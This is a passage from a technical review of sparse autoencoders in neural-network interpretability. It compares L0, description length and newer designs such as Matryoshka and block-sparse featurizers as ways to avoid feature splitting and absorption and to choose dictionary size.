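Other splits are harder to judge. The smaller SAEs had a latent for the token "P" at the start of a word, and the larger ones had many latents for "P" in different contexts. Ayonrinde and colleagues give this as an example of undesirable splitting, which uses up the dictionary without explaining much more. Bricken and colleagues thought the single "P" latent was the strange one, because if these neurons responded to "P" the same way everywhere, the model could get the same effect from simple statistics about which token follows which. The narrower latents also had different effects on the model's predictions.

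Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise. If so, splitting would end once every feature had its own latent. But L0 can keep falling after that if the dictionary adds latents for combinations of features. They also observed that latents from a smaller SAE sometimes merged as well as split, so the splits didn't form a tree. Some of the merged latents may represent combinations, although the smaller SAE may also have divided the features differently.

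### Feature absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described a less visible problem. A latent seems to stand for a broad concept but is inactive on some examples of it, because a latent for a narrower concept activates on them instead.

They first produced this feature absorption in a toy setting with four features, represented by perpendicular unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty recovered all of them. They then made one of the rarer features occur only with the common one, as the word "short" occurs only with "starts with S". The common feature's latent switched off whenever the rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's latent had a dictionary vector that combined both directions. The SAE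 used one active latent instead of two on 5% of inputs, with no loss of accuracy.

Absorption needs no extra dictionary vectors, since the SAE had four latents in both cases. Including the dictionary in the description length therefore does not discourage absorption.

A short proof shows why training leads there. Let f₁ be the direction of the broad feature and f₂ the direction of the narrow one, and suppose both are present on a fraction p of inputs. Chanin and colleagues consider SAEs with a degree of absorption δ between 0 and 1:

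- The encoder rows are f₁ − δf₂ and f₂.
- The dictionary vectors are f₁ and f₂ + δf₁.

When both features are present, the broad latent is 1 − δ and the narrow one is 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁, which equals f₁ + f₂ for every δ. The two latents sum to 2 − δ, so raising δ lowers the L1 penalty. At δ = 1, the broad latent is off and L0 has fallen by p.

Absorption reduces the sum of the latents somewhat less than it does in the proof, where the narrow latent's dictionary vector grows to a length of 1.41. If all dictionary vectors must have length 1, the sum is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1, instead of from 2 to 1. It still decreases over the whole range, so the conclusion holds.

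Absorption can also be partial. When the team varied the broad feature's strength slightly, its latent often stayed on at a low value, such as 0.22 instead of 1, on inputs with both features. This lowers the L1 penalty but leaves L0 unchanged.

To look for absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues prompted language models to name the first letter of a word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations and found the SAE latents that best matched it. In a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 was active on most tokens that begin with S but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", was active instead. Its dictionary vector contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Setting latent 1085 to zero affected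 the model's answer far more than setting any other latent to zero. This effect disappeared when the team removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent's vector beforehand.

They defined the absorption rate as the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly. A token counts as absorbed only if all the main latents for its letter are inactive and one other latent, whose vector contains some of the letter's direction, clearly has the largest effect on the answer. This measure probably underestimates absorption, because it misses partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the letter together. Even so, they found absorption in every SAE they tested. The rate rose as the dictionary got wider and as L0 fell, the two changes that lead towards a lookup table.

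At low L0, the first-letter latents were usually right when active but missed many examples. At high L0, they missed fewer examples but also activated on more tokens with other first letters. No SAE matched the linear probes.

A sparsity penalty can also hide narrow features inside a broad one. *HiPACE* (2026) analyses a family such as fruit, with n members present at once, each with a component of size α that the others lack. A single latent for the family leaves an error of nα². Using n latents removes that error but adds n − 1 active latents. If each active latent costs λ, the two options tie at

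λ = α² × n/(n − 1)

and the single latent wins at any higher penalty.

### Is the hierarchy missing from the network?

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the training objective is enough to explain why SAEs lack broad latents. With an L1 penalty, an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that is active only when another is active, unless their dictionary vectors point in the same direction. This rules out having both "dog" and "labrador", because every labrador is a dog. Splitting replaces "dog" with a latent for each breed, while absorption narrows "dog" to "any other dog". The absence of a "dog" latent is therefore no evidence that the network lacks the concept.

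Dorrell checked the rule on about 3,700 latents of an SAE for GPT-2 small. On the kind of text the SAE was trained on, none of the 14 million pairs violated the rule, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. With enough latents, the analysis also gives a lookup table, although activations in the same direction from the bias b can share a dictionary vector.

If the problem comes from concepts occurring together, making them occur together less often should reduce it. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) does this by masking parts of the text during training, and reports less absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. *C²R* (2026) attributes the problem to objectives that select the sparsest code for each input separately, and adds a penalty that encourages the SAE to select latents consistently across inputs.

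A limit on how many latents can be active together also causes splitting. If a feature spans more dimensions than that limit, an SAE can keep the error low only by splitting the feature, according to *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). The 24 latents that tiled a circle at an L0 of 1 are a simple example.

There is also evidence that many latents reappear in larger SAEs. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the dictionary vectors in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE. They also tested whether single latents could identify concepts in known hierarchies, such as places and biological species. Average scores for both broad and narrow concepts were highest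 at the two largest sizes.

This is good evidence that wider dictionaries don't replace all their broad latents, but it is weaker evidence against absorption, because a latent can miss many examples and still count as a match. In Chanin and colleagues' toy experiment, the broad latent missed a fifth of its examples but kept exactly the right dictionary vector. Its activity would still correlate with the true feature at about 0.87, which is also above the 0.7 threshold Peng and colleagues use to match latents by activity.

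Peng and colleagues also raised k as they widened the dictionary, from 32 in the smaller SAEs to 128 in the two largest. A latent for words beginning with "a" became less accurate at middle widths and recovered at the largest ones. They had predicted this dip as an effect of width, but it disappeared when they gave the smaller SAEs the same k as the largest. They concluded that splitting may come mainly from k being too low. A researcher who minimises L0 instead lowers k as the dictionary grows.

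Their largest SAE for one of the models contained 114,762 pairs of broad and narrow latents, including "Food" and "Potatoes". Dorrell's rule excludes such pairs when one latent is active only with the other, but the rule applies to the best solution under an L1 penalty. With TopK and k = 128, leaving "Food" active on a text about potatoes does little harm if the SAE has latents to spare.

### Two concepts that sometimes occur together

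Ayonrinde and colleagues use a simple case to compare L0 with description length. Two concepts, A and B, are each present or absent. One SAE has a latent for each concept. The other has three latents, one each for A alone, B alone, and both together, so at most one is active at a time. Both SAEs reconstruct every input exactly.

If A occurs on a fraction p_A of inputs, B on p_B, and both on p_AB, the first SAE has an L0 of p_A + p_B and the second has an L0 of p_A + p_B − p_AB. The third latent therefore lowers L0 by p_AB, the frequency of the pair.

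For description length, a latent that is active on a fraction p of inputs takes

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits on average. The table applies these formulas to concepts that each occur on 10% of inputs. The last column gives the length if the sender can choose codewords for whole combinations of latents.

| Frequency of the pair | Latents | L0 | Bits, latents coded separately | Bits, latents coded together |
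|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| 0.01 (independent) | A alone, B alone, both | 0.19 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| 0.05 | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.848 |
| 0.05 | A alone, B alone, both | 0.15 | 0.859 | 0.848 |

When the two concepts are independent, L0 favours three latents and description length favours two. When they occur together on 5% of inputs, both favour three.

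The last column is the same for both SAEs because both codes specify whether the input contains neither concept, only A, only B, or both. Their description lengths differ only by the bits wasted when each latent is coded separately. Separate coding wastes no bits on two independent latents, but it always wastes a few on the three-latent SAE, because one active latent already implies that the other two are off. Independent additivity allows separate or joint coding.

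The threshold for adding the third latent is also low. If each concept occurs on 10% of inputs, three latents give a shorter description than two once the pair occurs on about 2.5% of inputs, which is 2.5 times the chance rate. For rarer concepts, the threshold approaches e (about 2.7) times the chance rate. Related concepts such as "French" and "Paris" probably occur together much more often than that.

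Counting the dictionary's own length changes little when the dataset is large. If A and B each occur on 1% of tokens and the pair occurs on 0.1%, ten times as often as chance, a third latent for the pair saves about 0.002 bits per token. Over a billion tokens that is 2 million bits, while an extra dictionary vector for GPT-2 small takes about 11,500 bits. Minimising description length therefore permits many combined latents, and whether it favours one depends on how often the concepts occur together, not on whether the network treats them as a unit.

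Independence alone doesn't guarantee that description length favours the parts. In the earlier example of three colours and three shapes, colour and shape are independent if all nine combinations are equally common. The six latents for single properties then take 6 × H(1/3) = 5.51 bits, but the nine latents for combinations take only 9 × H(1/9) = 4.53. The six latents waste bits because separate codewords can't use the fact that exactly one colour is always present. Coding the latents together takes log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits with either dictionary. With separate codewords, L0 and description length both favour the lookup table, unless the bits for its three extra vectors outweigh the saving.

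### Concepts inside other concepts

The second case that Ayonrinde and colleagues work through has one concept inside another. Every bird is an animal, so a "Bird" latent never needs to be active without "Animal". They compare two ways of representing this:

- **Separate latents:** one for birds and one for all other animals, never active together. This is full absorption. The description length is H(p_A − p_B) + H(p_B), where p_A is the frequency of animals and p_B that of birds.
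- **Nested latents:** one for all animals and one for birds. The sender gives the bird latent only when the animal latent is active, so the description length is H(p_A) + p_A H(p_B|A), where p_B|A is the share of animals that are birds.

They correctly conclude that nesting always takes fewer bits despite its higher L0, but the saving can be tiny. If 10% of inputs contain an animal and 2% contain a bird, the separate latents take 0.544 bits and the nested ones 0.541, a difference of less than half a percent.

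Even that difference comes from the choice of code. The sender can also code the separate latents conditionally, giving the bird latent first and the other only when there is no bird, which also takes 0.541 bits. If the sender instead codes each latent independently, as with A and B, the nested latents take H(0.1) + H(0.02) = 0.610 bits and the separate latents take fewer. This holds whenever animals occur on less than half of inputs, because H(p_A − p_B) is then smaller than H(p_A). Under the rule that Ayonrinde and colleagues apply to A and B, absorption therefore reduces description length as well as L0. Only their exception for latents arranged in a tree reverses the result.

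The paper also gives the wrong formula for the L0 of the nested code, p_A + p_B|A, which would be 0.30 in this example. The bird latent is active on 2% of all inputs, not 20%, so L0 should be p_A + p_B, or 0.12. This is higher than the 0.10 of the separate latents, so the paper's comparison of L0 is still correct.

### Several explanations with the same L0 and loss

L0 and loss can also fail to choose between two codes from a single dictionary. Suppose that three of its vectors satisfy w₃ = w₂ − αw₁. Then

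w₁ + w₂ = (1 + α)w₁ + w₃

so an activation equal to w₁ + w₂ has two codes. Both use two latents and reconstruct it exactly, but one explains it by latents 1 and 2 and the other by latents 1 and 3. In practice the SAE's encoder returns only one code, but another encoder trained with the same dictionary might return the other.

In a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, for layer 16 of Gemma 2, latents 2861, 12998 and 16146 roughly satisfy the equation with α = 0.01. According to the automatic descriptions on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, the first latent is about symbols and the second is about expressing inability.

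The example is weaker than the general argument, because with α = 0.01 latents 12998 and 16146 have almost the same dictionary vector. The two codes are nearly identical as sums of vectors and differ mostly in their written descriptions. The latents may still activate on different texts, since each has its own encoder row.

Description length can sometimes break such a tie. If α were 3, the second code would need latent 1 at a strength of 4. If that latent usually has a strength near 1, a strength of 4 is rare and takes more bits, so the first code is shorter. With α = 0.01, the strengths 1 and 1.01 would probably round to the same value. Which code is shorter would then depend mostly on which of the two similar latents is more common, and that is not evidence about what the network represents.

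Peng and colleagues avoid these ties by assuming that every set of 2k dictionary vectors is clearly linearly independent, which guarantees that an activation has at most one exact code with k latents. Three vectors in one plane violate this assumption, and ordinary SAE training doesn't enforce it.

### Matryoshka SAEs

If neither L0 nor description length reliably keeps broad latents intact, another option is to change the training loss. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) does this by nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones. In the paper's main experiments, the dictionary had 65,536 latents, and the SAE reconstructed each activation five times, using the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and then all of the latents. The loss was the sum of the five squared errors, plus a small term to prevent dead latents.

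The animal example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose "Animal" is in the smallest dictionary, "Bird" is only in the larger ones, and their directions are perpendicular with length 1. The smallest dictionary can't represent the bird direction, so its squared error on a bird is at least 1. If "Animal" switches off for birds, the error rises to 2. Absorption still removes one active latent, but it now lowers the loss only if the sparsity penalty for that latent is greater than the extra error of 1.

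In a small language model trained on children's stories, one of an SAE's 300 latents responded to female words, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average L0 kept the broad latent intact and also had narrower ones for names such as Lily and Sue.

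Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with six other designs. At an L0 of 40, Matryoshka SAEs had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, and needed an average of one latent per letter rather than three. They were also better at removing one concept without disturbing others. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost all measures, while other designs often got worse. Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train.

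But the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance at this L0, while BatchTopK explained 72%. A researcher who compared them on the plot of L0 against loss would choose BatchTopK, despite its much higher absorption rate. The simple bound on description length leads to the same choice. With 65,536 latents and 7 bits per value, both codes take 40 × (7 + 16) = 920 bits, and BatchTopK has the lower error.

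Nesting doesn't protect every broad latent from absorption. If "Animal" and "Bird" first appear in the same nested dictionary, no reconstruction has to use "Animal" without "Bird", so absorption lowers the training loss as much as before. The absorption rates also come only from first-letter concepts, which may not be typical of other concepts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also finds that nesting doesn't fully solve the problems of SAEs, and looks for ways to reduce the remaining redundancy.

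Matryoshka training orders latents from broad to narrow but doesn't record which narrow latent belongs to which broad one. The sender needs that information to use the shorter code for animals and birds. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) builds a hierarchy of concepts into the SAE, which also reduces computation. *Tree SAE* (2026) also learns a hierarchy, partly to avoid combined latents such as "red triangle".

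## Experiments that choose a dictionary by description length

Researchers have used description length to choose dictionaries for synthetic data, handwritten digits and vision models, but apparently not yet for a language model. Only the experiment on digits used it to choose both the width and the L0 of an ordinary SAE.

### The five steps

Ayonrinde and colleagues give a procedure for choosing an SAE:

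1. Set the highest acceptable loss. This can be the squared error, or the language model's prediction loss when the reconstructions replace its activations.
2. Train SAEs of different widths that stay within this tolerance.
3. Find the coarsest rounding of the latents' values that keeps the loss within the tolerance.
4. Count how often each latent takes each rounded value, including zero, and add up the entropies of all the latents.
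5. Choose the SAE with the lowest total.

Nearly all the compute goes into training. Comparing widths at equal loss means searching for the right L0 at each width, and wide SAEs take a lot of compute to train. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding the entropy to the training loss, so that a single run could minimise it directly. But the entropy of rounded values, like L0, has no useful gradient, so training would need an approximation. One option they mention is straight-through estimation, which rounds the values but ignores the rounding when it calculates the gradient.

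The procedure leaves some decisions to the researcher. An SAE that only just meets the tolerance has no room for rounding, so someone has to decide how much extra error to accept. The procedure also treats SAEs with the same loss as equally accurate, although they can preserve different information, as *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) found for GPT-2 small. The total in the fourth step covers only the code, not the dictionary.

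### A turning point in synthetic data

Before anyone had written this procedure down, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) described an experiment in which the right dictionary size was known. The team generated sparse vectors with a fixed number of nonzero entries and randomly projected them into 32 dimensions. Each vector entry had its own direction in the smaller space, and the task was to recover those directions from the projected data.

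The team used classical dictionary learning instead of an SAE. The algorithm alternates between finding sparse codes for the current dictionary under an L1 penalty and refitting the dictionary to those codes. They varied the dictionary size and the strength of the penalty, then plotted the squared error against the total information in the code and the dictionary.

The curve turned back when the dictionary size matched the true number of factors. Dictionaries of that size made up the Pareto frontier, so other sizes had a larger error, needed more information, or both. The vectors in the frontier dictionaries also matched the true directions best.

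A wider dictionary adds bits to the description in two ways. The dictionary itself has more entries, and each sample's code is longer because it has one entry per dictionary vector. Most code entries are zero and take only a fraction of a bit each, but there are many of them. Once every factor has a vector, extra vectors have to make the codes much sparser to offset the added bits.

Data of this kind suits the method because, when the nonzero entries fall at random, no combination of factors is common enough to justify its own vector. If factors often occurred together, extra vectors for the common combinations could reduce the total description length, and the curve might turn back at the wrong number of vectors. The team wrote that finding such turning points in real data would be significant evidence that "real features" exist.

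### Handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues found a similar turning point on MNIST. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on the images themselves, not on a network's activations, usually for more than 1,000 passes through the data. They compared SAEs whose squared error on test images was about 0.0150. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, as is usual, this error leaves roughly a fifth of the variance unexplained. Rounding the active latents to about 5 bits each added 0.0001 to the error, about as much as the errors differed between SAEs.

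The description was shortest at the intermediate width that gave stroke-like latents. Narrower SAEs had more active latents, and their description length rose in proportion to L0. Their latents looked like small fragments of digits, and in the densest SAEs they began to resemble the broad, overlapping patterns that principal component analysis produces. The widest SAEs had whole-digit latents, and few were active, but identifying them took more bits.

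This experiment is the most direct evidence for the proposal, because choosing by description length avoided the SAE that minimising L0 would have selected, even though the description length didn't include the dictionary. It is also the only one of these experiments in which an SAE is known to have gone far towards becoming a lookup table.

However, the location of the minimum may depend heavily on the small size of the dataset. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the bound k(B + log₂ D) gives about 15 bits per active latent, so reducing L0 by 10% shortens the code unless it requires more than tripling the dictionary size. A minimum therefore appears only where widening the dictionary has almost stopped lowering L0. In the calculation for GPT-4, that didn't happen until only two latents were active.

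MNIST has only 60,000 training images, and the tolerance applied to images outside the training set. Wide SAEs may have stopped improving because they were memorising training images. Ayonrinde and colleagues also noticed that the number of dead latents began to rise at about the same width as the description length, though they didn't test this systematically. If overfitting is the cause, training on more digits could move the minimum description length towards wider SAEs with more specialised latents.

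Counting the bits needed to describe the dictionary could favour a narrower SAE, perhaps one with fragments instead of strokes, because 60,000 images are too few to make the dictionary's share negligible. Each dictionary vector has 784 numbers, one per pixel. At ½ log₂ 60,000, or about 8 bits per number, a dictionary of 1,000 vectors adds about 104 bits per image. If ten latents were active, the code itself would take at most 150 bits.

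The argument for strokes also depends on how a sample of latents looks. Judging latents by eye is reasonable for digits, since people know how they write them, but it would be much harder for a layer of a language model.

### Blocks instead of single directions

Fel and colleagues used description length to choose the number of dimensions in each unit of the dictionary. Their block-sparse featurizer replaces each dictionary vector with a block of b vectors. An active block can add any weighted sum of its vectors to the reconstruction, so it covers a b-dimensional region instead of a single direction. In the simplest version, the encoder keeps the k blocks with the largest coefficients overall, so k is the number of active blocks, and setting b to 1 gives back the SAE.

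Blocks can lower the number of active units without making each unit more specialised. For example, a single two-dimensional block reproduces a whole circle exactly, without tiling it. Fel and colleagues found a real case in Inception-v1, where separate neurons and separate SAE latents respond to curves at different angles. One block was active for curves at every angle, and its coefficients encoded the angle.

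The description-length study used 288 featurizers trained on the final layer of DINOv3, the vision model also used to set the error tolerance. Each activation represents one image patch. The dictionaries had 4,096 to 32,768 blocks, with 8 to 64 active at a time and 1 to 32 dimensions per block. The grid excluded the largest combinations of these settings.

Reconstruction improved with more blocks, more active blocks, or more dimensions per block, so it couldn't be used to choose the best setting. Description length, which here includes all four terms, has a minimum because larger blocks leave less error to correct but have more coefficients to send.

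They tested three designs. The first used perpendicular vectors within each block and an encoder that reused them. Its description was shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions when the target error was 20% of the variance, and the best block dimension fell slightly as the dictionary got wider. The second had a free encoder and decoder, and its best block dimension was between one and three. The third replaced the fixed k with a penalty on the blocks' strengths. It tolerated the largest blocks but left more error.

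The minima were shallow, and Fel and colleagues are more confident in the general advantage of blocks than in any particular dimension. That advantage is less uniform than they suggest, because in some settings of the second design the best dimension was one, meaning that an ordinary SAE had the shortest description. A separate measurement supports the figure of two to four, since blocks that could use up to 16 dimensions used about three on average.

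The comparison between blocks and SAEs is also less even than it looks. Each curve in the study holds the number of units fixed, so a featurizer with four-dimensional blocks has four times as many dictionary vectors and active coefficients as the SAE at the start of its curve, while both need the same number of bits to identify the active units. A featurizer with 8,192 four-dimensional blocks, 16 of them active, is more closely matched by an SAE with 32,768 latents, 64 of them active, and the study's grid included both. Identifying the active blocks takes about 164 bits and identifying the active latents about 664, but the SAE can combine any 64 vectors, so it may leave less error.

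No SAE in the grid had more than 64 active coefficients, while some block featurizers had as many as 384. An SAE with 150 or 200 active latents might have had a shorter description than any SAE in the grid. Even the sparsest featurizers had eight active blocks, so the study didn't test anything close to a lookup table.

### What blocks don't fix

In synthetic tests, where the true features are known, blocks recover them much better than single directions do, but not perfectly. Fel and colleagues tested a mix of straight and curved features. On average, a block reconstructed 93% to 97% of the variance of its matching feature, while a latent in an ordinary SAE reconstructed about 53%. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, built a test with 128 features, half of them straight and half curved. Their featurizer had 256 three-dimensional blocks, and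 the number active on each sample matched the number of features in it. It recovered 77% of the variance on average, compared with 36% for an SAE with the same number of parameters.

Some curved features were split between two blocks. The splits varied with the random initialisation, and every feature had a single block in at least one of ten runs. Splitting still occurred with exactly 128 blocks for the 128 features. A dictionary of the right size can therefore represent features wrongly, so a turning point in description length at the true number of features wouldn't prove that training had found them.

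Jerpelea and Ananthram also tried to learn the size of each block during training. They mixed blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but the larger blocks tended to have larger coefficients overall and were selected too often. Subtracting a penalty proportional to each block's dimension, which they call an MDL score, didn't solve the problem. This penalty is much cruder than a count of bits, since it doesn't depend on how many bits the coefficients need or how much error they remove.

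They calculated that the mixed dictionary would reach a lower loss than the uniform one if each feature were in a suitable block. Training didn't find that arrangement, because moving a feature from one block to another raises the loss for a long time before lowering it. A better formula for description length wouldn't remove this obstacle, because choosing the trained dictionary with the shortest description only helps if training has produced a good dictionary.

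### Driving models

Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, applied the same four-part measure to networks that predict traffic scenes and plan a car's movements. Their featurizer lets each block contribute to neighbouring positions in the image and corrects its first reconstruction once. They call the number of dimensions in a block its rank.

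The experiments used 12 dictionaries, one for each combination of three models and four ranks (4, 8, 16 and 32). Every dictionary had 1,024 blocks, with 64 active per token. For each model, the rank-4 dictionary had the shortest description at target errors of 20%, 10%, 5% and 1%. It also had the shortest description in all 216 checks that varied how many bits the stored parameters take, how many tokens share them, and how the measure treats noise.

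The checks provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they all recalculate the description lengths of the same 12 dictionaries. Tao and colleagues trained each dictionary from only one random seed. More importantly, the lowest rank they compared was 4. Rank 4 gave a shorter description than the higher ranks, but the shortest might be at rank 1, 2 or 3, which were all among the best dimensions in Fel and colleagues' study.

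The standard calculation counts 32 bits for each stored parameter, which heavily favours low ranks on a small dataset. SimWAM, one of the models, has 3,072-dimensional activations, and its smaller training set has about 200,000 tokens. If the dictionary's storage is divided among those tokens, it adds about 2,000 bits per token at rank 4 and 16,000 at rank 32. The most informative checks are therefore those that leave out storage. Rank 4 still gave the shortest description length in those checks, so the bits for the extra coefficients at higher ranks must exceed the bits saved by reducing the error.

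Tao and colleagues instead chose the number of blocks and the number active by reconstruction quality. Going from 1,024 blocks to 2,048 or 4,096 didn't improve any of their three measures of reconstruction in any model, unlike the steady improvement on DINOv3. This is probably because training was limited to 800 driving scenes and 2,400 updates. With 64 of 1,024 blocks active, the dictionaries they compared by description length were even further from a lookup table than Fel and colleagues'.

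### Language models

No published study appears to have trained a range of language-model SAEs and selected one by description length. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 1,405 bits for GPT-2, but only for a single existing SAE, which they didn't compare with any others.

More recent work refers to the MDL principle without applying it in this way. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) studied the language model Qwen 3.5 using latents that respond to products of pairs of coordinates. They call description length the natural measure of how complex such latents are, but they train with a different penalty, which encourages each latent's activity to be concentrated on few inputs. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) presents an experiment on the small photographs of CIFAR-100 as a validation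 of the principle. The method uses fewer dictionary vectors at a lower error, which the paper treats as a sign of a shorter description without measuring the description's length in bits. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* uses a similar penalty to compress the visual representations in models that handle both images and text.

For language models, Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective and recommend trying several widths to see which suits the task.

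A rough calculation suggests what description length would favour for one language model. Fel and colleagues' measure can compare SAEs with different losses, because it includes the bits needed to correct the remaining error. The SAEs that Koriagin and colleagues trained on Llama-3.1 8B, all with 32 active latents, can serve as an example. Going from 64,000 latents to 128,000 lowered the loss from 0.297 to 0.280. If the error shrinks by the same proportion in all 4,096 dimensions, this saves

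4,096 × ½ log₂(0.297/0.280) ≈ 174 bits

per token. The table compares this kind of saving with the added bits, using the 1.28 billion tokens of the longer runs to share the dictionary.

| Change in width | Bits saved on the error | Bits added to identify latents | Bits added for the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 249 | 32 | 0.8 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 211 | 32 | 1.5 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 174 | 32 | 3.1 |

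On these figures, the widest SAE has the shortest description, and a still wider one would probably do better. But the savings depend on the error being above the target in all 4,096 directions. If that were true of only a fifth of them, the last doubling would save about 35 bits and add about 35. The preferred width therefore depends on the error tolerance and on how evenly the error is spread, which a single loss figure doesn't show. Every SAE in the comparison had 32 active latents, so the calculation also can't show whether a sparser or denser code would be shorter.

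## Whether the sparsest or shortest code finds the right features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features the network represents on each input. Below that value, latents stop matching features even if the dictionary is exactly the right size. If so, choosing L0 from a plot of L0 against loss is not just a matter of how much error a researcher will accept for shorter explanations. An L0 that is too low would also make latents stop matching features long before the SAE comes close to being a lookup table.

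### A toy model with a known L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main evidence comes from synthetic activations with 50 features, which are perpendicular directions in a 100-dimensional space. Some features are more common than others, and some pairs occur together more or less often than they would by chance. On average, 11 features are present at once, so the true L0 is 11. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents on these activations and set L0 to 5, 11 or 18.

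At an L0 of 11, every latent matched one feature. At 18, many latents still did, but others mixed features. At 5, every latent mixed several features, and the latents for common features were the most distorted.

Mixing features in this way lowers the training loss. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an SAE by hand from the true feature directions. When they limited it to five active latents, its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE. The hand-built SAE leaves out about six of the 11 features present, each with a strength near 1. A mixed latent reduces this error by including a little of the features that usually occur with its own. The trained SAEs had lower error even at an L0 of 1 or 2, where their latents hardly resembled the true features. Someone comparing the two on the usual plot of reconstruction against sparsity would therefore choose the trained SAE over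 the correct dictionary.

A smaller toy model shows what the mixtures contain. It has five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One feature is correlated with the other four. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution and set L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a component of the first. This component was positive when the two features tended to occur together and negative when they tended not to. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Steering with that latent could push the model's activations in a direction that corresponds to no concept.

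If L0 is too low early in training, raising it later doesn't fully correct the features. In the 50-feature model, SAEs that started with an L0 of 2 and went up to 11 still had many wrong features at the end, while SAEs that started at 20 and came down to 11 learned the right ones.

The correct L0 also rises with width, from 7.6 at 25 latents to 11 at 50. An SAE with 25 latents should mainly learn the 25 most common features, and on average 7.6 of those are present. Its latents were cleanest near that L0, though still imperfect. A researcher who widens the dictionary to reduce L0 is therefore lowering L0 while its correct value rises.

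### Why a low L0 mixes features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso first prove the result for two perpendicular features and two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. In their example, the first feature occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both occur on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. Each feature has strength 1 when it occurs. If each latent matches one feature, the SAE loses one feature whenever both are present, for an average error of 0.4. If the first latent's vector instead combines the first and second features in the proportions 0.6 to 0.4, the error rises from 0 to 0.31 when the first feature is alone but falls from 1 to 0.08 when both are present, so the average drops to 0.15.

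The proof omits an even better solution. In this example, the second feature never occurs alone, so its latent can represent both features together. The SAE then reconstructs every input exactly with at most one active latent, as in feature absorption.

A second theorem covers any number of features. Suppose latent i is active and feature j is present, but latent j isn't among the k largest. Adding a small amount ε of feature j's direction to latent i's vector changes the average squared error by about

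−2ε × P × E[mᵢmⱼ]

Here P is the fraction of inputs on which this happens, and E[mᵢmⱼ] is the average product of the two features' strengths on those inputs. All other inputs contribute only terms in ε², which are negligible when ε is small, so the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error.

This formula doesn't fully explain the experiments. Strengths are positive, so it predicts positive mixing between any two features that meet the condition, whether or not they are correlated. In the five-feature model, the mixing was negative for negatively correlated features, and uncorrelated features didn't mix. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso remark that the correlation determines the sign, but the formula can't produce a negative sign. The decoder bias probably explains the difference, since the theorem assumes no bias. A bias can supply the average amount of every omitted feature. A latent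 then helps only by predicting when a feature is more or less common than average, which depends on correlation.

The theorem also doesn't single out the true L0 for TopK SAEs, because its condition holds whenever some inputs contain more than k features. The true L0 is an average, so many inputs contain more features than that, and training a TopK SAE with k set to the true L0 still somewhat favors mixing features. BatchTopK largely avoids this problem because it can use more latents on inputs with more features.

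### Looking for the right L0 in language models

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure called decoder pairwise cosine similarity. It is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of dictionary vectors. If many latents pick up part of the same feature, their dictionary vectors become more alike. Two otherwise perpendicular vectors of length 1 that contain amounts γᵢ and γⱼ of a shared feature have a cosine similarity of γᵢγⱼ.

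In the 50-feature toy model, this average was lowest at the true L0, and for the narrower SAEs it was lowest near 7.6. The average also worked for JumpReLU SAEs, whose L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of sparsity penalties.

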